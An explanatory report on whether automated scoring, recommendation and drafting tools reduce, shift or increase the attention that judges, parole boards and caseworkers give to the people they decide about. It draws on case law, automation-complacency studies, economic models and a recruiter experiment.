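# Effects of automated decision tools on human attention to the people they judge

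## What attention to a person means here, and how it is measured

Automated decision tools are software that scores, ranks, recommends, summarises or drafts as part of a decision about a person. Courts use them when setting bail, benefit offices when looking for overpayments, and police forces and immigration authorities when deciding whom to examine. Some act without human involvement. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, gives the example of MIDAS, a Michigan program that charged more than 40,000 benefit claimants and billed them for about five times what they had received. Of those charges, 93 percent were wrong.

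Elsewhere, a human still signs the decision. This report calls that judge, caseworker or officer the decision-maker, and calls a decision-maker a reviewer if their task is to check a tool's output before it takes effect. People disagree about how tools affect the decision-maker's attention. Some think the defendant or claimant gets less of it. Others think the tool takes over routine work and leaves more attention for hard cases, or shifts attention to other parts of the file. Still others think little changes, because officials gave people little attention to begin with or because they ignore the tools.

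### One file, and where a tool could enter it

In 2006 an English court convicted a man named Osborn after he allegedly brandished an imitation firearm at his estranged wife's home. Halfway through his six-year sentence, in February 2009, he was released on licence (under conditions) and recalled later the same day for breaking those conditions, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of his case (2013). Osborn asked the Parole Board, which decides whether such prisoners go free, for an oral hearing to give his own version of events. The Board refused and decided from the documents alone. UKSC Blog's *Case Preview Osborn Booth v The Parole Board* reports that it refused because the disputed facts were "not essential" to the outcome.

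The dispute was over a decision made on paper, without software. But software could be used on a file like Osborn's in at least five ways. It could select the case by flagging which released prisoners to recall or which recalled prisoners should get a hearing. It could put a risk score on the first page, estimating how likely he is to reoffend. It could recommend release or refusal. It could condense the police report, the probation officer's notes and Osborn's own letter into a page, which might reduce his account of that day to one line. And it could draft the refusal, with reasons, for a Board member to sign.

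Selection, summaries and drafts affect attention differently. Selection determines whether anyone looks at the man at all. A summary limits what the Board member can take in, however conscientious she is. A draft leaves her reading unchanged but contains reasons she may never have thought of, and a later court will treat those reasons as evidence of what she thought.

### What counts as attention

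Attention here means taking in and weighing the particulars of a person's case, including what they say. It is separate from accuracy and leniency. Someone who releases every defendant charged with shoplifting without looking at their cases will be right about most of them if most would have come back to court, and a careful reader can still get a case wrong. A judge can also free people as inattentively as she can jail them. Agreement with the tool doesn't show whether someone paid attention, because a person who reads the whole file and a person who reads none of it will often reach the same result.

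The Board refused an oral hearing to Booth, the other prisoner in the UKSC Blog's preview, because it saw no realistic chance of his release and so thought a hearing would make no "material difference". If the Board was right, its decision was accurate even though it had declined to listen to him. Whether he would still have grounds for complaint depends on what hearings are for.

### Why courts treat attention as something they owe

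In Osborn's litigation, Lord Reed, for the Supreme Court, rejected the lower courts' argument that fair procedure exists to produce better decisions by bringing out the facts and the issues. If that were its only purpose, a sufficiently accurate tool would satisfy the duty and nobody would need to listen. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, from Administrative Law Matters, recounts that he accepted that hearing people tends to improve decisions, but gave two further reasons for it. First, people with no say in a decision about themselves feel a "sense of injustice", and a fair procedure respects their dignity. Second, listening to those who have something relevant to say keeps what officials do in line with the law they are meant to apply. Lord Reed also tied the first reason to practical consequences, citing research on prisoners' anger at procedures they thought unfair and its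 effect on their motivation.

The best-known American statement of the duty is Chief Justice Hughes's sentence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), "The one who decides must hear." In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order setting the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents sued. They alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from consulting his staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but he did not make the order. The Court held that on those facts the agents had not received the "full hearing" the statute required.

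Hughes allowed examiners to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, but the decider must himself "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies his order. On that reading, an official may use a tool to sort a file, just as he may use a clerk, but may not sign on the strength of the sorting alone. *Morgan* is a limited precedent here because it interpreted one statute, about a proceeding that resembled a trial, and Hughes set ordinary executive business apart. Pasquale builds on the case to argue that, in all but trivial or routine matters, people are due a human judgment, a chance to explain themselves, reasons for the decision and an appeal. He concedes that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has ruled on whether the hearing must be before a human being.

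European law comes closer to using the word, since the right to be heard requires an authority to give due attention to what a person submits. The Irish case of M.M. shows what a breach might look like without any computer. M.M. feared serious harm in Rwanda and applied for protection after his asylum claim was rejected. According to EMN Ireland's *MM v Minister for Justice and Law Reform*, the minister refused, relying "to a large extent" on the earlier decision, which had doubted his credibility. M.M. argued successfully that officials had to hear him on the second claim too. The complaint would be much the same if the minister had relied on a risk score instead.

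English judges have disagreed about whether an official who takes up a case that another official decided on the papers may simply review the first decision. *R on the application of Brockie v Parole Board* (2025) sets out two readings of what the Supreme Court said in Osborn's case. One judge took it to forbid mere review, while another took it to forbid only a "results-led approach", in which the official asks whether a hearing would alter the outcome. The difference matters to anyone whose job is to check an output, because a reviewer who asks whether the output is defensible passes on the second reading but may fail on the first, which seems to call for a fresh look at the person.

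Whichever reading prevails, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the official weighed the evidence as required, because the losing party ordinarily can't question him about it. The Kansas City agents eventually got the Secretary to testify and questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, since courts may not probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's.

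### The traces attention leaves

The remaining evidence is indirect. Time per case is the easiest to collect, with a stopwatch in the public gallery or from a computer log. Very short times are the most informative, because nobody can read a forty-page file in fifteen seconds. Longer times are hard to interpret. A window stays open while its user is at lunch, an experienced caseworker reads faster than a new one, and a tool that fetches documents may shorten the search without changing how long the official spends reading. Logs of which documents an official opened have a similar limit. They show which documents she cannot have read in the original, but she may have read a summary of those, and she may not have read the ones she opened.

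Eye-tracking equipment comes closer to measuring reading itself by recording fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. But it works best in a laboratory, where participants know they are being watched, and a person may look at a sentence without giving it any weight. Researchers can also count the questions a decision-maker asks the person being judged, which have the advantage that the defendant can notice them too. However, the questions may come from a script, and there are none to count when a decision is made from documents alone.

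In *Tired Judges?*, Williams combined several of these traces for 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions, measuring how far judges engaged with a case and how often they departed from the prosecutor's request. Williams used a case's place in the order and the length of the session as proxies for fatigue. Fatigue was associated with less engagement in one judge and with different bail amounts in both. Two judges are a small sample to generalise from, but the study shows why it is useful to measure engagement and outcomes separately, since the second judge's bail amounts changed without a similar drop in engagement.

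Lawyers trust written reasons more than any other evidence of attention. In *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, Smith (2026) argues that judges should write them whenever they do anything other than release a defendant on a bare promise to return, because having to write forces a judge to engage with the person and the law. He also foresees that judges could evade the requirement by using boilerplate. Reasons are evidence of attention only if they contain something that could not have gone into the next defendant's order, and even that test becomes less reliable once software can draft case-specific detail.

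### A thousand cases

The acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the human decides as the tool proposed, is the figure agencies most often have available and the easiest to misread.

Suppose a tool processes 1,000 cases, and its output matches what a careful reader would decide in 950 of them. A careful reader who goes through every file accepts those 950 outputs and overrides the other 50, that is, decides differently from the tool. A colleague reads a random half of the files and accepts the output for the rest without reading them. About 25 of the wrong outputs are in the half she reads, so she overrides about 25 and accepts about 975. Someone who reads nothing accepts all 1,000.

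| Reviewer | Accepts | Acceptance rate | Wrong outputs caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 950 | 95% | 50 |
| Reads half | 975 | 97.5% | 25 |
| Reads none | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads none, overrides 50 at random | 950 | 95% | 2 or 3 |

A 95% acceptance rate is therefore consistent with full attention, and it is only five percentage points below the rate of a reviewer who pays no attention at all. Nor does the lower rate prove that a reviewer paid attention. As the last row shows, a reviewer who wants to look busy can reach it by rejecting cases at random or to meet a quota.

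If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer reads a share *r* of the files, the acceptance rate is 1 − *e* × *r*. The acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to work out either share. A rate of 97.5% could mean that the reviewer reads half the files with a tool that errs 5% of the time, or every file with a tool that errs 2.5% of the time. Ranking two offices by how often their staff override makes little sense for the same reason. If a tool is wrong in a fifth of cases, someone who reads half the files accepts 90% of its outputs and looks more vigilant than the careful reader in the table.

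These reviewers' decisions differ only in the 50 cases where the tool is wrong, and normally nobody knows which 50 they are. One remedy is to have independent readers go through a sample of cases from scratch, but that requires the reading that the tool was supposed to save. Another is to insert wrong outputs on purpose, known as seeded errors. If there are 20 of them, the careful reader catches all 20, the one who reads half the cases catches about 10 (rarely fewer than 6 or more than 14), and the one who reads nothing catches none.

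The calculation optimistically assumes that anyone who reads a file spots the error in it and never overrules a correct output. It also assumes that careful readers agree on what is correct, which they often don't on questions such as dangerousness or credibility. Seeded errors may be cruder than natural ones, and reviewers who have heard about the test may read differently while it lasts. A deeper limitation is that seeded errors test whether the reviewer notices when the tool fails, and give no information about the 950 people whose outputs were right. If the reviewer reads nothing, these people still get the correct decision, but without a hearing in the *Morgan* sense. They have lost something on Lord Reed's view in Osborn's litigation, though not on the lower courts' view.

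### How much attention there was to lose

A tool can reduce attention to a person only if someone was giving that person attention before the tool was introduced. Bail hearings are the best place to measure that earlier attention, because they are public and observers can time them.

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, is the most thoroughly litigated example. State law required judges setting bail to weigh the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's ability to pay and the safety of the community. But according to Smith's account of the court record, up to 45 arrestees at a time went through successive video hearings of one to two minutes each, almost never with a lawyer and often under instructions not to speak. The hearing officers used a paper schedule that matched offences to bail amounts. In 2015 they set bail below the schedule in 7.2 percent of cases and above it in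 10.7 percent, so they followed it in about 82 percent. Judges reviewed the amounts one business day later and changed them in fewer than 1 percent of misdemeanour cases.

By the arithmetic above, a rate over 99 percent does not indicate inattention if the amounts were right over 99 percent of the time. That is hard to believe, because the schedule was based on the offence and the law also made ability to pay relevant. The federal district court concluded that neither the hearing officers nor the judges were making individualised assessments. This was not a recent decline. Smith cites Malcolm Feeley's 1979 study of Connecticut's lower courts, where judges set bail from a scale based on the charge although the statute required them to consider the defendant's ties to the community.

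Reporters have timed even shorter hearings. The Texas Observer's *Videos of Dallas Bail Hearings Show Assembly-Line Justice in Action* describes footage in which hearings routinely last under 15 seconds. In Chicago's bond court, a reporter for The American Prospect watched 276 hearings over three months and found that defendants with private attorneys, a slim minority, averaged 166 seconds before the judge. Those with public defenders got less. In England, The Justice Gap reports on research that drew on only 28 detention hearings in magistrates' courts. Decisions took a few minutes, and the reasons, if the court gave any, often had little to do with the particular defendant. Litigants and journalists seek out bad courts, so these figures are probably towards the low end.

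Stemen and Griffin's *Some Observations* was more systematic, with observers using the same form in four Illinois counties before and after September 2023, when a state law abolished cash bail and rewrote the rules for detention hearings. Before the change, hearings ran four to six minutes, and judges gave no reason for between 49 and 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. Afterwards, the median hearing was hardly longer, but when prosecutors asked for detention, the median rose to between 10 and 30 minutes and judges always gave reasons. The comparison is a little unfair to the old system because these longer hearings were for more serious cases. Even so, it suggests that the old procedure was a big reason hearings had been so short, and that judges could give a defendant more time when the law required it.

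Large caseloads make it harder to give each person individual attention. Smith quotes an estimate that more than 13 million misdemeanour cases were filed in the United States in 2015. In the Harris County case, the district court ordered written reasons for certain bail decisions, but the appeals court struck down the requirement, stressing how many opinions it would take.

How much harm or good a tool could do depends partly on how much attention people receive without it. In a 15-second Dallas hearing, the judge gives the person almost no attention that a tool could reduce, and a score that made the judge pause would be an improvement. A tool could reduce attention far more in a half-hour Illinois detention hearing, or in the oral hearing that Osborn asked for. The starting level is harder to establish for benefit claims and other decisions made at a desk, because observers can't time them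 as they can court hearings. The Illinois baseline also already includes the use of tools. Stemen and Griffin found that before the reform, when Cook County judges did mention something specific to the defendant, it was most often a risk assessment score or the person's parole or probation status.

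## Why a tool might lower, shift or raise attention

Most of the theory about why people stop checking machines comes from cockpits and control rooms, where lapses can be fatal but researchers can study them safely in simulators. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on two failings that had mostly been studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated process too little to notice when it fails. Automation bias means using a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both involve attention drifting away from whatever the machine is handling.

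### From competing tasks to missed errors

In their account, a person has more to do than she can attend to at once. A machine handles one of her tasks and she does the others by hand. She looks after the manual tasks first, because they go wrong without her. How much she neglects the automated one depends largely on how much she trusts the machine. While the machine works, checking it less does no harm, so she learns that she can check even less. If she notices a failure, her trust drops and she starts checking again.

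People who don't notice that a tool has failed can make two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act on a problem because the tool gave no warning, as when a caseworker overlooks an underpayment because her software didn't flag it. An error of commission is following a tool's advice when it is wrong, as when a caseworker demands repayment of a debt that the software miscalculated.

Automation complacency depends on having other tasks to do. In laboratory studies, people who only had to watch an automated gauge caught nearly all of its failures, but they missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

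People may let a tool's advice replace their own search for three reasons. First, it saves effort. People tend to take the least demanding route to a decision, and accepting an answer is easier than working one out. Second, they may think the machine's analysis is better than their own and assume that it has already covered whatever they would have looked at. Third, people often work less hard when a colleague shares the job, and they may treat the machine as a colleague.

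These reasons lead to different predictions. If saving effort is the main cause, attention should fall most where files are long and tedious. If the tool's authority is the main cause, an official who thinks the tool is bad should keep reading as before. Shared responsibility could lead even that official to read less if she believes somebody else will answer for the result. It can also have this effect when no machine is involved. The Harris County judges who almost never changed a bail amount were reviewing the work of human hearing officers.

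### Where the eyes went

In one early experiment, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist that pointed them towards the wrong action. Of the pilots with an electronic checklist, 75 percent followed the wrong advice, against 25 percent of those with a paper one. The result doesn't show whether the pilots who followed the wrong advice failed to look at their instruments or looked and believed the checklist anyway.

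Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers using an automated aid that warned them of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. At one point the aid failed to warn them of one. The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

A third set of experiments resembles casework more closely. Participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, and when something breaks, an aid offers a diagnosis. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each click shows a reading for ten seconds. Checking most diagnoses takes two to four readings. The researchers can therefore compare the readings a participant opened with the ones she needed to open, as an agency could do with a log of opened documents.

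*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier studies with this simulator in which between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened the readings they needed, while a minority had checked everything and still made the error. This suggests that the main problem was failing to look at the evidence, and that weighing it poorly was a secondary one. The range is too wide for any one of these percentages to be quoted as the rate at which people follow bad advice.

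But people can look at information without taking it in. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed an automated gauge on the display that participants were using for a manual task, so that they had to look at both, yet complacency persisted. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some participants called up information that contradicted the aid but apparently didn't take it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Other participants took in the contradiction but discounted it.

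A caseworker may accept a wrong output for at least three reasons. She may not open the claimant's letter, she may read it without taking it in, or she may understand it but give it too little weight. A document log would show only whether she opened the letter.

Researchers disagree about whether a tool that does more of the task causes more neglect. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose study Manzey and colleagues summarise, gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both versions improved decisions when the aid was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommendation. On that evidence, a tool that recommends detention is riskier than one that only supplies a score.

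However, Manzey and colleagues found about as much complacency and automation bias with each of the three aids they tested on 56 engineering students in the space capsule. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the repairs, and the third carried them out once the participant had agreed. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had earlier found that people checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. That result is hard to interpret because the veto had a fixed time window, which also changed the time pressure.

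### What carries over to a case file

The space-capsule task has much in common with reviewing a file. In both, a tool proposes an answer, the evidence is a few clicks away, and other work is waiting. For a caseworker, that work is the next file in the queue. A pilot has to divide her attention between tasks at the same moment, but a caseworker could give each file her full attention if the office allowed enough time. An agency can change a caseworker's load by changing the number of files it assigns her.

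Feedback is a bigger difference between simulators and officials' work. In a simulator, participants eventually see the fault, and in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people return to checking when they notice a failure. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected their participants more strongly than reliable performance did. Officials often never find out about a failure. If a judge detains a man because of a high score, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. If a claimant doesn't appeal a wrong refusal, the caseworker doesn't learn that it was wrong.

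ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a model in which a decision-maker trusts a machine more after following a recommendation that proves correct. But sometimes she can't observe whether the machine was right, for example because she decided against any follow-up, and her trust doesn't change. Her own decisions therefore bias what she learns about the machine, and she may never find out how to use it well. In offices, both undeserved trust and undeserved contempt for a useful tool could last longer than they would in a cockpit.

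Pilots and officials also have different incentives. A pilot in a real aircraft will suffer from her own mistakes, while an official who wrongly refuses a claim usually won't. But a judge who overrides a high risk score and releases someone who then commits a crime may have to explain herself in public. That prospect could shift her attention towards the reasons for detention without reducing it overall.

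Like tests that use seeded errors, these experiments measure only how well people check a machine. Their most important limitation for this report is that nobody in them had their own account of events to give. A gauge has one correct reading and is unaffected by whether the pilot checks it, whereas no set of two to four readings would settle whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

### When looking less is the sensible choice

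The word "complacency" implies fault. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. A person who rarely checks a very reliable instrument may be dividing her attention exactly as she should, and she will still miss some failures.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua builds a mathematical model of a similar idea and tests it on professional recruiters. The person in the model knows exactly how good the machine is and reasons without error. She is still less attentive as the machine improves, and her decisions can get worse as a result.

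The model concerns job candidates, but it applies equally well to a defendant who either will return to court (*q* = 1) or won't (*q* = 0). Before seeing anything, the judge thinks he will return with probability *p*. The tool then gives her a score *s* between 0 and 1, whose precision depends on a number *a*. Scores have density *a* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ among defendants who will return and *a* (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ among those who won't. At *a* = 1 every score is equally likely in both groups, so the tool is useless. As *a* grows, the scores of those who will return cluster near 1 and those of the others near 0.

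Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the judge's new estimate after she sees the score, called the posterior:

P(*q* = 1 | *s*) = *p* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*p* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹]

She can now go along with the more likely answer or examine the case herself. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Examining the case always reveals the right answer but reduces her payoff by *C*, which is between 0 and 1/2. If she examines it, she gets 1 − *C*. If she doesn't, her expected payoff is the larger of the posterior and one minus the posterior. So she examines the case only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise the tool's output has made her sure enough to go along with the more likely answer.

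Suppose that *p* is 1/2 and *C* is 0.2, so that examining a case costs her a fifth of what being right is worth. She looks only when the posterior is between 20 and 80 percent. At *a* = 2 the formula becomes very simple, because the posterior equals the score and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. She examines 60 percent of cases. In the other 40 percent she goes along with the score, which is wrong a tenth of the time, so she gets 4 percent of all cases wrong. The same calculation for other values of *a* gives:

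| Precision *a* | Errors if the tool decided alone | Cases the judge examines | Errors of judge and tool together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 1.2% |

Errors peak at about 4.4 percent, when *a* is between 2 and 3, and then decline, which is why Dell'Acqua describes accuracy as U-shaped. Attention, however, falls with every improvement in the tool. At *a* = 5, the judge gets nearly 99 percent of cases right while examining 6 percent of them. On Lord Reed's view of what a hearing is for, the problem would have become worse, but an agency that monitored only errors would conclude that it had gone away.

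The judge in this example is better off with each improvement to the tool. Her accuracy minus her effort rises from 0.80 without a useful tool to 0.84 at *a* = 2 and 0.91 at *a* = 3. The extra mistakes harm the defendants. *C* depends as much on how the office treats its staff as on how hard the files are. It rises with caseload and falls when judges face consequences for mistakes. If *C* were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the judge with the *a* = 2 tool would examine 80 percent of cases and get only 1 percent wrong.

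The assumption that effort always produces the right answer overstates judges' accuracy. Dell'Acqua makes it for simplicity, and says that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped, with accuracy dipping and then rising above its starting point. Suppose that examining a case gives the right answer 95 percent of the time and the effort cost is still 0.2. Without a useful tool, the judge gets 5 percent of cases wrong. Errors rise to about 9 percent at *a* = 2, fall to 6 percent at *a* = 3, and reach 1.7 percent at *a* = 5, which is lower than careful reading alone could achieve.

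The assumption of perfect effort also implies that a judge who underrates the tool can only improve her decisions, because distrust makes her read the file and reading always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua points out that this excludes an overconfident person who overrules a more accurate machine. If judges can err when they read, more reading can lead to more mistakes. Someone who wants judges to read every file even when the tool is very accurate would then have to rely on reasons for a hearing other than accuracy.

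### How a tool could make someone look harder

The judge in the example above examines every case until the tool becomes useful, but many real decision-makers don't examine every case to begin with. In *Human and Machine* (2023), Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt consider a person whose attention is limited from the start. They use the theory of rational inattention, a branch of economics in which people choose how much information to take in and every piece takes mental effort. The machine supplies some of the information accurately and with no effort from the human, who has to find out the rest.

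They show that the machine's input always makes decisions more accurate overall, though it may make particular errors, such as false positives, more common. Even highly accurate input can lead the person to put in more effort. This happens when the person is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or by having several tasks at once, whereas the aviation research would suggest the most neglect under those conditions.

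Dell'Acqua's formulas can produce the same effect from a different starting point. Suppose that 90 percent of defendants return to court, and *C* is still 0.2. Without a tool, the judge releases everyone without examining their cases. She is right 90 percent of the time, which is better than the 0.80 that would remain after subtracting *C* for an examination.

With the tool at *a* = 2, most scores leave her at least as confident as before. But some put a defendant's chance of returning below 80 percent, which makes her doubt her habit. She examines about 13 percent of cases, and her errors fall to 4.9 percent. She also makes a new kind of mistake in about 7 cases in 10,000, when a very low score leads her to detain, without examining the case, someone who would have returned.

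This is a serious argument for tools in places like the Dallas bail court, but it relies on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that the judge treats a worrying score as a reason to look into the case rather than as the answer. The second is that she is able to look into it. If she has no file and no time, *C* is above 1/2 and no score will make her examine anything. The people she examines may also not welcome the extra attention. In this example, nearly two-thirds of those she newly examines would have returned to court, and she used to release them without examining their cases.

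The models make different predictions about accuracy because they rest on different assumptions about effort. In Dell'Acqua's model, the judge either examines a case and becomes certain or doesn't examine it at all. If the tool makes her 80 percent sure and she skips the examination, she loses the certainty she would otherwise have had. In a rational inattention model, she can read a little or a lot, and she stops once she is sure enough. She reads only if the tool leaves her less sure than that, so she ends up at least as sure as she would have been alone, though she may have read less. Real files probably fall somewhere in between, since opening one and finding one's place takes some effort before any reading begins.

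### Where the saved time goes

People who favour these tools often argue that much of the work on a file consists of finding dates, addresses and earlier decisions, which software can do faster and with fewer mistakes. The official can then spend her time on what only she can do, such as listening to a defendant or judging whether an explanation is sincere. The space-capsule experiments lend this some support, because the automated aids freed capacity that participants then used. Manzey and colleagues found that participants with the aids did better at both the main task and their secondary tasks, and felt less burdened.

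The argument becomes stronger if the tool also makes listening more worthwhile. Suppose a benefit office has stopped payments to people who missed an appointment, and must restart them for anyone who had a good reason for missing it and whose income is still low enough. Thirty percent of the claimants meet the income test, and half have a good reason, whatever their income. The caseworker can check either fact, and each check takes 0.2 units of effort on the same scale as before.

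If she refuses everyone, she is wrong in 15 percent of cases. Checking everyone's income and then reading the letters of those who qualify would take an average effort of 0.26 per case and gain her only 0.15, so she leaves the letters unread. If a tool checks the incomes with no effort from her, reading the letters of the 30 percent who qualify takes an average effort of only 0.06 per case and removes all the errors. The tool therefore leads her to read the explanations that could change her decision.

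A tool's effect on attention depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. If software cuts the work on each file from 20 minutes to 10, a caseworker with an eight-hour day can spend the saved 10 minutes on each claimant's own account, or she can close 48 files instead of 24. Managers can count closed files more easily than they can measure how well caseworkers listen. Detention hearings in Illinois grew longer after a change in the law, which suggests that it may take a rule to protect time for the people being judged.

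A fact that seems routine enough for software to retrieve safely may be the whole dispute for the claimant. Her record might list a missed appointment on 3 March, when the office had sent the letter to her old address. Once that entry is at the top of the screen as an established fact, her explanation can look like an excuse. Osborn had much the same difficulty with the file that recorded his breach of licence.

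The aviation research and the freed-time argument are compatible because attention moves away from the tasks a tool appears to handle and towards the tasks it leaves. If software fetches the records, listening to the person is one of the remaining tasks and may get more attention. A score that seems to sum up the person may reduce that attention, because understanding the person then looks like a task the machine has already done.

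### A person as a member of a class

The arguments so far concern how much effort an official makes. Some ethicists think that a tool also changes what she sees when she looks. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, in *Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care* (2023), argue that using AI in decisions increases moral distance, the remoteness that makes it easier to treat people badly. This distance is partly physical, because officials and the people they judge meet less often, and partly bureaucratic, because the decision passes through a complicated process that nobody involved fully understands.

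A risk score adds distance between judge and defendant because it describes a group to which the defendant belongs. Software calculates the score from features he shares with other people, such as his age and number of arrests, and from what those people went on to do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning to judges who receive scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that the scores rest on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

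The worry is that an official will read the score as a description of the man himself and treat anything that distinguishes him from the class as an exception he must prove. His account of the day he was recalled doesn't change the score, so it can seem irrelevant even to an official who reads all of it. In the terms used here, she takes in the particulars of his case but fails to weigh them.

The psychological evidence for the moral-distance argument is suggestive at best. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer people went on giving what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was in the same room, but a score doesn't change whether the defendant is in the room. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested something closer and found that people gave less to a named child in need when they also saw statistics about others in the same situation. This result fits the argument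 well but isn't firm, because Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with a larger sample and found no support for the underlying effect, that people help an identified victim more than a statistical one.

Defenders of scores can also reply that officials sorted people into classes long before they had software. The Harris County bail schedule put everyone charged with the same offence into one class. A score based on ten facts about a defendant puts him into a much smaller class, and may help a judge see that he is a much lower risk than his charge suggests. Some distance from the defendant can also be useful, because a judge who attends closely to him also notices irrelevant details such as his accent and clothes.

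This reply is stronger where the alternative to the tool is a schedule than where it is a half-hour hearing. It also leaves the central claim untested. In Dell'Acqua's model, if examining cases took no effort, a judge would examine all of them and the tool would do no harm. If moral distance is a real effect, it should remain even when decision-makers have plenty of time and have read the whole file. One could test for it by giving decision-makers unlimited time with a file, showing only half of them a score, and checking whether the person's own explanation changes fewer minds among those who saw the score.

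## Experiments with recruiters, officials, judges and mock cases

Most experiments on scores and recommendations record only what participants decided, not how closely they examined each case first. To test the model in which people examine fewer cases as a tool improves, Dell'Acqua also timed professional recruiters and counted their clicks as they opened sections of each résumé.

### Recruiters who knew how good their tool was

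The experiment, published as a working paper in 2022, involved 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience each. They reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job, deciding whether to interview each candidate and stating how confident they were. At first the screen showed only the candidate's name and buttons that each opened one section of the résumé, such as education. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

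The recruiters had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone. The résumés came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. Judging a single quality is a narrower task than almost any official decision. A judge setting bail, for example, has to weigh several things against each other.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned about a quarter of the recruiters to work without a tool. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and were told which accuracy to expect. Everyone reviewed four résumés unaided and then eight under their assigned conditions, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 résumés, for which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.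 The table's figure for each tool is the average among recruiters without a tool plus that tool's estimated effect.

| Tool | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé | Agreed with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Almost always right | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% | 84.8% |

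The 75 percent tool, the weakest, slowed recruiters down by ten seconds per résumé compared with those who had no tool, a difference too large to put down to chance. Recruiters with the two better tools spent about a second and a half less per résumé than those without one, which could easily be chance. So although Dell'Acqua describes recruiters with good tools as "falling asleep at the wheel", the timings don't clearly show that these recruiters looked at résumés for less time than they would have unaided.

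This differs from the prediction of the simplest version of Dell'Acqua's model, in which someone without a tool examines every case, so a useful tool can only reduce her effort. The real recruiters put in little effort to begin with. At 20 seconds each, 44 résumés take about 15 minutes, and Dell'Acqua had hired them for an hour. The result is closer to Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt's argument that a machine's input can lead people to put in more effort, although they were writing about people short of time, and these recruiters had plenty.

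Recruiters with the 75 percent tool may not have spent the extra ten seconds on the candidate. They clicked only slightly more often than the others, and the difference could be due to chance. They may have read the same sections more carefully, or they may have spent the time wondering how much to trust a recommendation they knew had a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The extra time also fell from about 12 seconds per résumé in the first half of the main task to about 8 in the second.

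### Did the worse tool lead to better decisions?

Dell'Acqua's main reported result is that recruiters with the 75 percent tool were more accurate than those with the 85 percent tool. Dell'Acqua chose two measures of accuracy in advance. The first, the share of correct decisions, differed by one percentage point between the groups, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two tools had identical effects. The second combines the decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale. Recruiters scored about 7.4 with the 75 percent tool and about 7.2 with the 85 percent tool, a borderline result (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

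According to a further analysis, the lower score came from following the 85 percent tool too often. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the tool's quality affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it, which is doubtful because the two groups also spent different amounts of time on the task.

The gap in accuracy between the recruiters and their tools is much larger. Recruiters with the 85 percent tool were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted all of its advice. Those with the near-perfect tool were told it was more than 99 percent accurate, yet they departed from its advice in about 15 percent of cases and were almost always wrong to do so. These recruiters would have made better decisions if they had ignored the résumés and followed the tool.

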